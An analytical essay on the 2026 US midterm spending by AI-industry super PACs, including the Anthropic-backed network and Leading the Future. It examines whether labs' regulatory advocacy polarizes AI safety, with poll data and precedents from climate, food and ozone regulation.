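Adam Kovacevich runs the Chamber of Progress, a trade association that opposed SB 53. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), he says Leading the Future was a direct response to Anthropic's growing part in AI legislation. Without it, he says, the fight would not necessarily have happened.

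But the investors had other reasons to act. Fairshake, a super PAC network funded by the cryptocurrency industry, spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections, supporting friendly candidates and attacking hostile ones. Sledge describes the newer industry super PACs as copies of it. The AI industry had also just lost a fight over preemption when the Senate removed a clause in a larger bill that would have blocked state AI laws, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). That gave investors who disliked those laws a reason to turn to elections even if Anthropic had said nothing.

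Anthropic's donation probably did more than its lobbying to turn the fight into a contest between two labs. Leading the Future spends its money on politicians, so it doesn't harm Anthropic directly, but Anthropic loses if legislators become afraid to sponsor the bills Anthropic supports.

### The race in New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who once worked for the data company Palantir, co-wrote New York's RAISE Act. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for the Manhattan congressional seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up. The district is so Democratic that the winner of the primary was likely to win the seat.

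Leading the Future made Bores its first target, according to NOTUS. It warned in an early advertisement that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules." By February 19 the network had spent $1.1 million attacking him, and Public First's Democratic arm was spending $450,000 to support him (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race*, 2026).

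Bores lost on June 23 to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, who won with 39% of the vote. The result did not give Leading the Future an opponent of AI regulation. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

News reports give very different totals for the AI money in this race:

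| Account | Total | For Bores | Against Bores | Whose spending it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michigan Public, June 22 | Over $15 million | Not given | Not given | Groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, up to the day before the vote |
| Rogelberg, June 26 | $27 million | $19 million | $8 million | All super PACs that favor safety rules, and Leading the Future |
| Sledge, October 29 | $21.3 million | Not given | Not given | The two networks only |
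| Stan, November 5 | About $23 million | About $15 million | Over $8.1 million | The two networks, as described |

The accounts agree that just over $8 million was spent on attacks on Bores, so they differ mostly on how much was spent supporting him. Subtracting the attacks from Sledge's total leaves about $13 million for Public First, $2 million less than Stan's figure. Stan's figure may include the nearly $2 million that a separate super PAC of Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, spent on Bores. Rogelberg's total also covers other groups, and it looks right for all AI money because White's figures for the three most expensive races imply about $27 million for this one.

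That primary also distorts the national totals. White counts $50.2 million of AI money that benefited Democrats and $28.8 million that benefited Republicans. But he counts all the money spent for and against Bores as benefiting Democrats, because the attacks on him helped other Democrats. Without that race, about $29 million benefited Republicans and about $23 million benefited Democrats.

### What happened in November

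After the primaries, both networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. White calculated that 72% of tech money went to competitive contests, but that figure includes cryptocurrency money and primaries such as the one Bores lost.

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Its only large spending in a competitive race was for South Carolina's Senate seat, where two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million to support the Republican, Darline Graham, according to Stan. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline." *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) puts the AI money behind Graham at $4.5 million, and *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*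 (White, 2026) puts it at nearly $4.1 million.

Both networks had mixed results in the competitive races White lists. Leading the Future spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout win a Republican primary in North Carolina, and she lost in November. Public First spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, who lost his seat to Manny Rutinel, a Democrat who had campaigned for AI regulation. But it also spent $960,000 supporting Rhett Marques in an Alabama Republican primary, and he lost in November, even though the state had redrawn the district to favor Republicans.

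Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against regulation. According to Stan, Sam Altman had already concluded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million unspent.

### Why the results don't show what the money did

A super PAC can build an impressive record by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92%, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that its side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Kovacevich says AI super PACs also usually support incumbents, who nearly always win.

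The losses are just as hard to interpret. Democrats won control of Congress, and *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections* (Zimmermann, 2026) attributes the results to the war with Iran and rising costs, which hurt Republicans whether or not an AI group had supported them. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) gives more weight to voters' anger about data centers. Without the $4.8 million, Graham might have lost by more, or by less if the money helped Andrews's nickname for her stick.

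The advertisements often weren't about AI either. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes one from American Mission that called Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress, a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI. American Mission spent about $372,000 on it, and Gober won his primary. His win doesn't show what his voters think of AI regulation. In a survey by Blue Rose Research, AI ranked 29th in importance among 39 issues.

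The effect of the attacks on the Bores race is hard to isolate because so much happened at once. Lasher was the favorite and benefited from $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor. Nathan Calvin of Encode argues that the attacks backfired, since Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. But many millions of dollars of friendly advertising could explain Bores's rise without any backlash. Kovacevich dismissed such arguments as spin, saying "You only need to spin when you don't succeed" in a news report that Encode AI reprints.

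Both White and Kovacevich think that the networks mainly want to send other politicians a message. If so, the effect would show up in bills that legislators never introduce or quietly weaken. This is hard to measure because legislators who drop an idea rarely say why. The visible signs don't suggest that legislators are very afraid. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, attacked AI super PACs in his campaign for the state Senate and won. By December, the main proposals in Congress were stricter than the one Anthropic had been circulating in private.

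### Does the spending cost Anthropic credibility?

The Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that wants stricter limits on political money, includes labs that ask for regulation in its criticism of the AI industry's political spending. Its report *The AI Industry's Influence Operation*, published on September 29, 2026, counts Anthropic as part of a small group buying influence, along with OpenAI, Altman, Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz. Together they had given over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors. The report compares them to the oil, drug and cryptocurrency industries.

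It argues that when the companies pay for both sides of the debate, they also influence what the debate is about, and the public's concerns about jobs, privacy and the environment get less attention. This argument doesn't depend on which rules a donor wants, so someone who thinks Anthropic's proposals are good could still accept it. The two networks' disagreement over preemption is important, but a voter who mostly worries about losing a job might reasonably feel that neither represents them.

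In a May complaint, the Campaign Legal Center also alleged that Leading the Future was hiding its real vendors by paying more than $30 million to newly created Delaware companies. Leading the Future says its tactics are legal. The Federal Election Commission doesn't have enough members to rule on the complaint, according to Bot Mutiny.

Anthropic justified its political giving by saying that "vast resources have flowed to political organizations" that oppose more regulation, and that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while governments made AI policy. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) quotes the company's call for "flexible regulation". It is reasonable to argue that if only one side spends, every legislator who considers a safety bill has to expect attacks and no help. Bores lost, but other legislators also saw that he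 got about twice as much support as opposition.

The ban on using Anthropic's gift for elections gives the company only limited protection. A nonprofit that receives $20 million for public education can spend more of its other money on campaigns, and because Public First Action doesn't disclose its donors, outsiders can't check how it keeps the two apart. The public may also not hear about the restriction. Bloomberg Government's headline said the money was for candidates, and Rogelberg's headline described the Bores race as a fight between Anthropic and OpenAI.

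The $20 million gift is weak evidence that Anthropic is sincere. It equals about 0.03% of a year's revenue at the rate Anthropic was selling by August, so a lab that only wanted to look responsible could easily afford it. People who already suspect regulatory capture can also read the gift as an investment in friendly legislators. Anthropic also spent more on federal lobbying than OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026, at $1.56 million against $1.02 million, according to Michigan Public.

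No published study seems to have measured whether the donation changed what people think of Anthropic. The nearest evidence is a Data for Progress poll of over 3,000 likely voters in three Midwestern states, reported by Bot Mutiny. About three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had helped them. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants tougher rules, paid for the poll, and people may overstate how much a donor matters to them when a pollster asks directly. But the question covered AI super PACs in general, so the result should worry Public First as much as Leading the Future.

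Lasher seems to have made the same calculation. In his victory speech he told "the two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them on protecting children, jobs and the environment. He also promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores.

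## Does a lab's support make AI safety a partisan issue?

Republicans and Democrats want nearly the same rules for AI, but they disagree far more about AI companies and about whether to trust the government to regulate it. A lab that campaigns for a rule therefore risks shifting voters' attention from the rule to the lab.

### Borrowed opinions

Few people have a settled view on how often an outside evaluator should inspect an AI model. On such questions, people often go by which politicians support or oppose an idea, signals that political scientists call party cues. In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen asked liberal and conservative students to judge a generous or strict welfare plan. Without party information, liberals preferred the generous plan and conservatives the strict one. When told which party in Congress supported the plan, most sided with their own party,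 whatever the plan contained. They also denied that the party had influenced them.

In John Bullock's experiments in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011), when people knew something about a policy, that knowledge affected their opinion at least as much as cues from their party did. Party cues should matter most for obscure policies, and most AI bills are obscure.

Voters may react more to the opposing party's leaders than to their own. Stephen Nicholson's *Polarizing Cues* (2012) found that people moved away from a policy when they learned that the opposing party's leader supported it, but hardly moved toward one that their own leader supported. Similarly, Merkley and Stecula's *Party Cues in the News* (2021) found that Republican voters' skepticism about climate change followed what Democratic politicians said in the news more closely than what Republican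 politicians said.

The polling company Verasight ran the closest test on AI in June 2026, reported in *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). It asked 1,690 people about a proposal to make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a public fund, and told a random half that the idea came from Senator Bernie Sanders, who is on the left of American politics. Republican support was 59% without his name and 48% with it. Each version probably reached fewer than 300 Republicans, so the true drop could be much smaller or larger than 11 points. Sanders is also much better known than any lab, and no published experiment seems to have tested Anthropic's name in the same way.

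### How a company acquires a party

People infer a company's party from those around it. Anthropic hired several officials from the Biden administration, including Elizabeth Kelly, who had run the government's AI Safety Institute, and Amodei supported Kamala Harris in 2024. Congressional staff notice these ties, but most voters don't. Voters are more likely to have heard about President Trump's attack on Anthropic as left-wing, which identified the company to Republicans as an opponent without mentioning the bills it supported. In February 2026 Anthropic added Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, to its board. That might reassure a Republican senator's office, but news of it can't reach as many people as a president's post.

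Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022 and examined debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They list four things that can make a new issue partisan: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which older issue the new one becomes linked to. AI bills often won support from both parties when academics without party ties spoke for them and sponsors avoided subjects the parties already fought over. They mention technology executives and civil rights groups as advocates whose involvement can provoke the other side.

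Only about 2% of the legislators emailed for the survey took part, and it predates ChatGPT. Still, according to the paper, a lab that publicly fights for a bill is riskier than a professor who explains it, even if both want the same text.

Writing about corporate social responsibility, Roe (2025) argues that activists who couldn't win in politics pressed companies directly, and that their visible successes provoked the political opponents who had beaten them before. A lab's voluntary restrictions could have the same effect, since officials may ignore a company's principles until they constrain someone. Defense agencies had used Claude under Anthropic's restrictions since 2024, but the Pentagon didn't object to those restrictions until fall 2025.

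A company's allies can also pull it toward one party. The political scientist Jesse Crosson, interviewed in *Counterproductive interest group polarization* (Grossmann, 2025), finds that American interest groups increasingly take positions outside their expertise to stay in line with a party's coalition. They may lose the broader alliances they need to pass laws as a result.

### What polarization does to a bill

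In *Political Polarization and Nonmarket Strategy over the Policy Life Cycle*, Lyon and Maxwell (2025) model how a divided public affects a company that would rather not change its practices. A majority and a minority disagree about whether a problem is real, and the minority takes it more seriously. In each round, people average their beliefs with those of the people they meet, who are mostly from their own side. The legislature acts only when the majority's belief passes a threshold.

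In an example with invented numbers, the majority is 60% of the population and starts out thinking there is a 40% chance that the problem is real. The minority thinks the chance is 95%. Everyone eventually settles on the population-weighted average, 62%. If a member of the majority has a 10% chance of meeting someone from the minority in each round, the majority's belief after t rounds is 0.62 − 0.22 × 0.75^t.

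In the model, ideological polarization raises the threshold because the majority dislikes government action more and needs stronger evidence. Affective polarization, in which the two sides avoid each other, slows the spread of beliefs.

| Belief the majority needs before it acts | Chance of meeting the other side in a round | Rounds until it would pass a law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 10% | 4 |
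| 60% | 10% | 9 |
| 55% | 5% | 9 |
| 63% | 10% | Never |

The company can also lobby to block a law once the majority wants one. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, the cost of blocking equals the amount by which the majority's belief exceeds the threshold. In the long run, that cost is 0.07 with a 55% threshold (the less polarized case) and 0.02 with a 60% threshold (the more polarized case). A company willing to pay 0.05 would eventually give up in the first case, but in the second it would lobby forever and the law would never pass. Polarization also makes activists campaign harder and the company resist them longer.

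The model takes polarization as given, so it can't be used to determine whether a lab's advocacy causes it. It also describes a company that resists rules, so it fits Anthropic's opponents better than Anthropic. But it does suggest that if AI regulation becomes a partisan issue, an investor who wants no AI law saves money and a lab that wants one is worse off.

### The Climate Action Partnership

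The best precedent for the labs is the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), which tried to use corporate support to get a climate law through Congress. Ten companies, including General Electric, DuPont, BP's American arm, Caterpillar and Duke Energy, launched it in January 2007 with four environmental groups. ConocoPhillips, the big American carmakers and others joined later. The members wanted mandatory limits on greenhouse gases through cap and trade, in which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit.

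Some prominent Republicans supported cap and trade before it became a Democratic idea. President George H. W. Bush signed a 1990 law that used it against acid rain, and John McCain campaigned on it as the Republican presidential nominee in 2008.

USCAP published a detailed *Blueprint for Legislative Action* in January 2009, as Barack Obama was taking office with large Democratic majorities. It proposed cutting emissions by 14% to 20% from 2005 levels by 2020 and initially giving away many emissions permits to protect electricity customers. Representatives Henry Waxman and Edward Markey used much of it in the American Clean Energy and Security Act, the bill on which Kennard tested her theory, and set a target of 17%. The House passed the bill that June by 219 to 212, with eight Republicans in favor and 44 Democrats against.

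In February 2010 BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar left the U.S. Climate Action Partnership. ConocoPhillips complained that the proposed climate legislation penalized American refineries and ignored natural gas, and Caterpillar said it would rather concentrate on developing technology. The House bill would have given electric utilities about a third of the permits free and oil refiners about 2%. BP and ConocoPhillips also belonged to the American Petroleum Institute, which had organized rallies against the bill the previous summer. In July Harry Reid, the Senate Democratic leader, gave up on passing the bill, and the Senate never voted on it.

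Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol explained the failure in *Naming the Problem* (2013). USCAP's leaders had modeled their strategy on the acid rain law, expecting moderate Republicans to accept a bargain between chief executives and environmentalists. Skocpol argued that such a bargain could no longer win over Republican legislators, because conservative think tanks, broadcasters and activists had spent years turning the party's voters against climate policy, and from 2009 the Tea Party movement threatened Republicans who compromised. Supporters of the bill had no comparable organization in congressional districts, and the bill's free permits and complicated rules gave ordinary people little to fight for. She preferred to sell the permits and send the money to citizens in equal shares.

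Joseph Romm, a climate blogger, replied that Skocpol underrated President Obama's failure to push for the bill and a Senate rule that in practice required 60 votes. The country was also in its worst recession since the 1930s. Skocpol's main comparison, the campaign for Obama's health care law, did organize across the country, but the final law passed with no Republican votes. Local organizing may have kept Democrats together, but there's little sign that it won over Republicans.

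The companies' support probably helped in the House. The bill passed by seven votes, and the permits for utilities made it easier for Democrats from coal states to vote yes. The companies' support doesn't seem to have won over many Republicans, which was what USCAP most wanted from it.

There isn't much evidence that the companies' support made climate policy partisan. USCAP spent all of 2008 campaigning for a policy that both presidential candidates endorsed. The Republican position hardened after a Democratic president adopted the policy. Pew's polls also suggest that party cues weren't the only cause. Between April 2008 and October 2009, the share of people who saw solid evidence that the earth was warming fell from 49% to 35% among Republicans, but fell further among independents, from 75% to 53%.

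Opposing companies may have been better at lobbying. In *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (2019), Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated that lobbying on both sides lowered the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points, because firms that expected to lose from it lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain.

Anthropic's coalition is narrower than USCAP's was, because it consists of one lab and some advocacy groups, and Anthropic's closest competitors often oppose it. But the parties had been fighting over climate change since at least the Kyoto agreement of 1997, and AI safety has no such history.

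### What each party's voters want

The gap between the parties on AI rules depends on how pollsters word the question, and it is small when a question only describes a rule. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted to keep rules for safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly." The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found slightly more support among Republicans than Democrats for a government test that AI must pass before use. Its respondents had considered the argument that regulation harms innovation, and many had found it persuasive.

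The partisan gap is much wider when a question involves the government, the president or a company. ScienceBlog reports that in an early 2026 survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg center, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little about AI. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) asked 1,541 voters about the Pentagon dispute, and Democrats and Republicans took opposite sides. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll, asked the same 1,007 likely voters both kinds of question.

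| What the pollster asked about | When | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A government test before AI is used (University of Maryland) | 2025 | 81% | 84% |
| Independent review of the most powerful models (Verasight) | June 2026 | 91% | 87% |
| Government power to block a risky release (Verasight) | June 2026 | 83% | 80% |
| Safety as a higher priority than innovation (*Trump and AI*) | September 2026 | 80% | 73% |
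| Government has done "too little" on AI (ScienceBlog) | Early 2026 | 77% | 53% |
| Approval of Trump's handling of AI policy (*Trump and AI*) | September 2026 | 4% | 40% |
| Siding with Anthropic over Hegseth (Change Research) | March 2026 | 78% | 14% |

Anthropic's boldest request is for a power to block releases, and Republicans support it almost as much as Democrats do. Respondents did not support it out of trust in Anthropic. In the same Verasight survey, only 9% thought AI companies propose rules out of a genuine wish to protect the public, and 43% thought the proposals mainly benefit the companies.

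Agreement in polls like these can be shallow. Few people object to safety reviews in the abstract, but an opposing campaign would give Republicans reasons to, most likely competition with China. A Politico poll summarized in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) found that 63% of Americans see a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but that they are split on whether to slow down if it means falling behind. Trump's voters put particular weight on staying ahead. In a Fox News (2026) survey, six in ten Democrats wanted the US to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. Even so, Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it when the question mentioned losing the lead to China.

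The gap between the parties does not appear to have grown since 2024, when Anthropic first became involved in a big state bill, as it should have if the labs' advocacy were dividing voters. That year, the AI Policy Institute's *Poll* found that 72% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans in California supported SB 1047. That 15-point gap is wider than the gaps in the 2026 questions about rules, though the question covered one bill in one state. The University of Maryland found little change between 2024 and 2025. According to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, Republicans had been the more worried party since 2021, but by June 2025 the two were level, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited.

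In March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the US to regulate AI effectively (Tech Brew, 2025). Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes this as a reversal of the earlier pattern. The obvious explanation is that Trump had replaced Biden, which could make Democrats less keen on a strong federal regulator, whatever the labs say.

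### Anthropic's standing with Republicans

Anthropic's general reputation is less partisan than its fight with Trump suggests. In the Harris Poll's annual ranking of the 100 most visible brands in America, which Axios (2026) published in May, Anthropic came 15th and its score differed by one point between the parties. OpenAI came 68th, and its score was 12 points higher among Republicans than Democrats, up from one point in 2024. Other AI companies had also become more popular with Republicans than with Democrats, but OpenAI's reputation had shifted furthest toward the Republicans, the party in power.

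Polls about the Pentagon dispute had very different results. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) reports a poll of 1,976 adults taken on February 25, two days before Trump's ban. Among Republicans who had heard of the dispute, 44% said penalizing Anthropic was necessary for national security and 39% called it government overreach. When Change Research asked two weeks later, after the posts by Trump and Hegseth, Republicans sided with Hegseth by 62% to 14%.

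It looks like voters are taking cues from their party, but the two polls aren't a clean before-and-after comparison. Change Research surveyed registered voters whether or not they had heard of the dispute, described it to them and named Hegseth. Morning Consult's figures cover only people who already knew of the dispute, and 12% of its respondents had heard a lot about it.

By June, 38% of Republicans trusted the government more than Anthropic to judge whether a model is safe, while 9% trusted Anthropic more, according to Verasight. Among all Americans, the split was 30% to 14%, and Democrats also trusted the government more. These results don't contradict the Harris ranking, because a Republican can think well of Claude as a product and still prefer Trump's officials in an argument. They suggest that Anthropic's endorsement would hurt a bill if opponents made the vote a choice between Anthropic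 and the president.

### How politicians have behaved

The clearest sign of bipartisan agreement in Congress came on July 1, 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a clause that would have blocked state AI laws. That September, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced models to a federal testing program. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026.

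Criticism of that bill also crossed party lines. In May, Tech Oversight (2026), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, polled voters in the districts of both lead sponsors, Obernolte and Trahan. The group attacked their plan to override state laws and said the plan would give companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic more power.

By December the main proposals leaned toward the Democrats. *The strongest AI bills yet* describes the revised FRONTIER Act as Trahan's. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, wrote the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act was a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Three proposals are too few to establish a trend, and Democrats had the most reason to write bills because they had just won Congress.

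State votes on the laws Anthropic supported weren't close to party-line votes. The 37 to 0 vote for SB 53 in California's Senate must have included at least seven Republicans, because the chamber has only 30 Democrats. New York's Senate passed the RAISE Act by 58 to 1. Both votes came before Sacks attacked Anthropic in October 2025 and before Trump signed an order that December directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

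Since then, the fights that attracted the most attention have been among Republicans. Politico's *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) reports that the administration told Republicans in Utah that it categorically opposed their AI safety bill. In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis, who opposes overriding state laws, pushed an AI "bill of rights" that failed. Both efforts came from Republicans in Republican states, and they would have faced opposition from national party leaders even if Anthropic had never endorsed anything.

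Trump gave his party no clear line on AI safety in autumn 2026. On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On September 29 he signed the voluntary accord with Anthropic and other companies, and on October 4 he announced a task force on AI. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the US far behind China, Reuters reported. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

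*Trump and AI* reports a poll that began the day after the hoax remark. Among Republicans, 77% approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI and 42% weren't sure. Nearly three-quarters of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. The remark seems to have had little immediate effect, although cues from a popular president are supposed to be powerful.

### An issue neither party owns

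Republican voters' doubts about the AI industry are partly about things other than safety. Stan notes that on the day of the midterms, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Republican and Democratic areas voted the same way, mostly over electricity bills, water and noise. Such measures have no party label on the ballot and no chief executive promoting them, so the results are good evidence that hostility to AI companies crosses party lines, but they are little help in predicting whether a Republican legislator would vote for outside evaluations of models.

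The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that promotes marriage and family, found in *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* that Trump voters in Republican states favored candidates who would regulate AI companies and make them liable for harm. Voters in its survey also agreed more with statements about AI by Pope Leo XIV and Hawley than with Marc Andreessen's. If party cues work as Nicholson found, a safety bill has better prospects in those states when people like Hawley promote it publicly and the lab stays in the background.

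AI safety could also become a Democratic issue if Democrats win elections on it. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found in September that 64% of likely voters wanted the government to regulate AI and that Democrats had a significant advantage on the issue. In May, University of Pennsylvania political scientist Matt Levendusky thought either party could still benefit, according to the Miami Herald (2026). The climate precedent suggests that the next Democratic president's support for an AI law would do more to turn Republicans against it than any company's support would.

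## Which companies in other industries asked for rules and kept their credibility?

The ketchup maker H. J. Heinz campaigned for a federal food law in 1905 and became the brand that worried shoppers turned to. About a century later, the cigarette maker Philip Morris campaigned for federal tobacco regulation, and the health charities backing the same bill told it to stop calling them partners. Both companies expected the rules to help their business.

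Four other cases help to explain the difference: the chemical company DuPont, a group of American car insurers, Facebook, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. All six cases can be compared by what the company asked for, what it stood to gain, what it gave up before any law forced it to, who vouched for it, and how the rule and the company's reputation fared. Heinz, DuPont and the insurers usually count as successes, though each success was more limited than it first appears.

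### Heinz and the ketchup war

Ketchup in the late 1800s was often made from waste. *Playing Ketchup* (D'Mura, 2025), a Library of Congress article, describes factories that used skins, cores and rotten tomatoes, and let the pulp ferment in barrels on the way to the bottling plant. Manufacturers colored the ketchup with dyes, often from coal tar, and added preservatives, mainly sodium benzoate. Some makers were careful, but shoppers had little way to tell which ones.

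Harvey Wiley, the chief chemist at the US Department of Agriculture, had wanted food standards since the 1880s. In the early 1900s he fed preservatives to young male volunteers, whom newspapers called the Poison Squad, and reported their stomach cramps and headaches. Heinz also used a preservative, benzoate. According to National Geographic's *How Henry Heinz used ketchup to improve food safety*, Henry Heinz told his general manager, Sebastian Mueller, to find recipes without preservatives. Mueller warned that the work would be expensive and that customers would return spoiled bottles under the company's money-back guarantee.

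He had reason to worry, because around 1900 the company's test bottles lasted about 60 hours before the corks popped, according to Gastro Obscura's *When Every Ketchup But One Went Extinct*. By 1906 Heinz had a ketchup that kept, made with ripe tomatoes and twice as much sugar, salt and vinegar as other brands. The company made 12 million bottles in the next two years with little spoilage.

Heinz's representatives had joined food safety campaigners at a meeting with President Theodore Roosevelt in 1905. Congress passed the Pure Food and Drug Act the following June, and Wiley then tried to use it against benzoate. A ban would have helped Heinz by raising its rivals' costs. Heinz's new ketchup cost two or three times as much as its competitors', which relied on benzoate to stay cheap. Heinz advised grocers to get rid of chemically preserved food before the government confiscated it, and ran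 a two-page magazine advertisement saying the government had found benzoate harmful. Rival ketchup makers lobbied Roosevelt against a ban and spread stories about exploding bottles.

The best evidence for Heinz's claim that ketchup could be made without preservatives came from two government analysts, Arvill and Katherine Bitting. Manufacturers had challenged Wiley to show how to do it, so he gave the Bittings the job. They examined more than 1,600 bottles, visited 40 tomato canneries and 20 ketchup factories, and published a working method in 1909. The method confirmed Heinz's claim and was available to every competitor.

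Heinz was less reliable about the chemistry. In 1908 a board of scientists appointed by Roosevelt judged benzoate harmless at less than half a gram a day, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still regards it as safe in small amounts. Heinz never got its ban, but by 1915 most large ketchup makers had dropped benzoate because customers had come to see it as a way of hiding bad tomatoes. That suspicion was often correct, which is probably why Heinz's reputation survived its mistake about the preservative.

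Writers disagree about how unusual Heinz was. According to National Geographic, his support for regulation shocked other industrialists, most of whom were trying to block it. But Wood (1985) showed in *The Strategic Use of Public Policy* that many food and drug manufacturers had substantial interests in a federal law and worked to get one. If so, supporting the Act set Heinz apart much less than paying to develop a different ketchup. His biographer Robert Alberts thought he acted from "idealism and noble purpose compounded with self-interest," and nobody seems to have found a way to tell how much each motive mattered.

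### DuPont changes sides

DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont promised in newspaper advertisements and before Congress to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. It then opposed most restrictions for more than a decade. In 1980 it helped found an industry group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, and soon stopped paying for research on substitutes.

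In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, calculated that growing CFC production would thin the ozone layer significantly in almost every scenario they tried. That September DuPont announced that it supported international limits on CFCs.

DuPont had a strong commercial reason to ask for limits on CFCs, as *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) explains. CFCs had become a cheap commodity, with too many factories and prices that had barely moved in real terms for over a decade. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large chemical companies could make them. But nobody would pay that much while CFCs were still on sale, so the market for substitutes depended on governments restricting CFCs. DuPont made a similar point in its *DuPont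 Position Statement on the Chlorofluorocarbon/Ozone/Greenhouse Issues* (1986), complaining that neither the market nor regulation had provided the incentives to commercialize alternatives.

The limits also had to be international. When the US banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, European producers carried on, and American companies lost an estimated 20% of the world market. A treaty would bind everyone, and it looked likely to be milder than the American law that DuPont feared, since its officials wanted 20 to 30 years for the change while the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted ten. Smith (1998) dates the expiry of DuPont's CFC patents to the 1940s, which contradicts the popular explanation that the company acted because they were about to expire.

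DuPont gave up very little in advance. Smith, its harshest academic critic cited here, found that until 1988 DuPont funded research into CFC substitutes at less than half the company's average rate. By then governments had signed the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by the end of the century. When US senators reminded DuPont of its old promise in February 1988, it answered that severe cuts would be "unwarranted, counterproductive and irresponsible."

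A month later, an international scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. Within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. A DuPont official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week. Maxwell and Briscoe don't find this very surprising, because the company had already made its commercial choice in 1986. They also report that a vice-president had urged colleagues to act before a competitor could do so and take the credit.

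Environmentalists accepted DuPont's help but had not forgotten its conduct over the previous decade. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council said that "a late conversion is better than no conversion at all," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. The head of the EPA also praised the decision.

DuPont then lost some of that goodwill. According to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects failed industry predictions, the company testified in January 1990 that ending CFC production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption." By 1991 its executives were urging the EPA to go faster. DuPont was still making CFCs in 1995 and said the government had asked it to. Greenpeace's *Du Pont* attacked a 1992 advertisement in which the company promised to stop selling CFCs, but only in the US and other developed countries.

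DuPont's change of position didn't win it favorable terms either. Congress taxed the extra profits that producers could earn as CFCs became scarce. It also restricted HCFCs, less damaging chemicals that DuPont had hoped would meet up to 40% of future demand. Electronics companies, the most profitable remaining market, switched to cleaning circuit boards with water.

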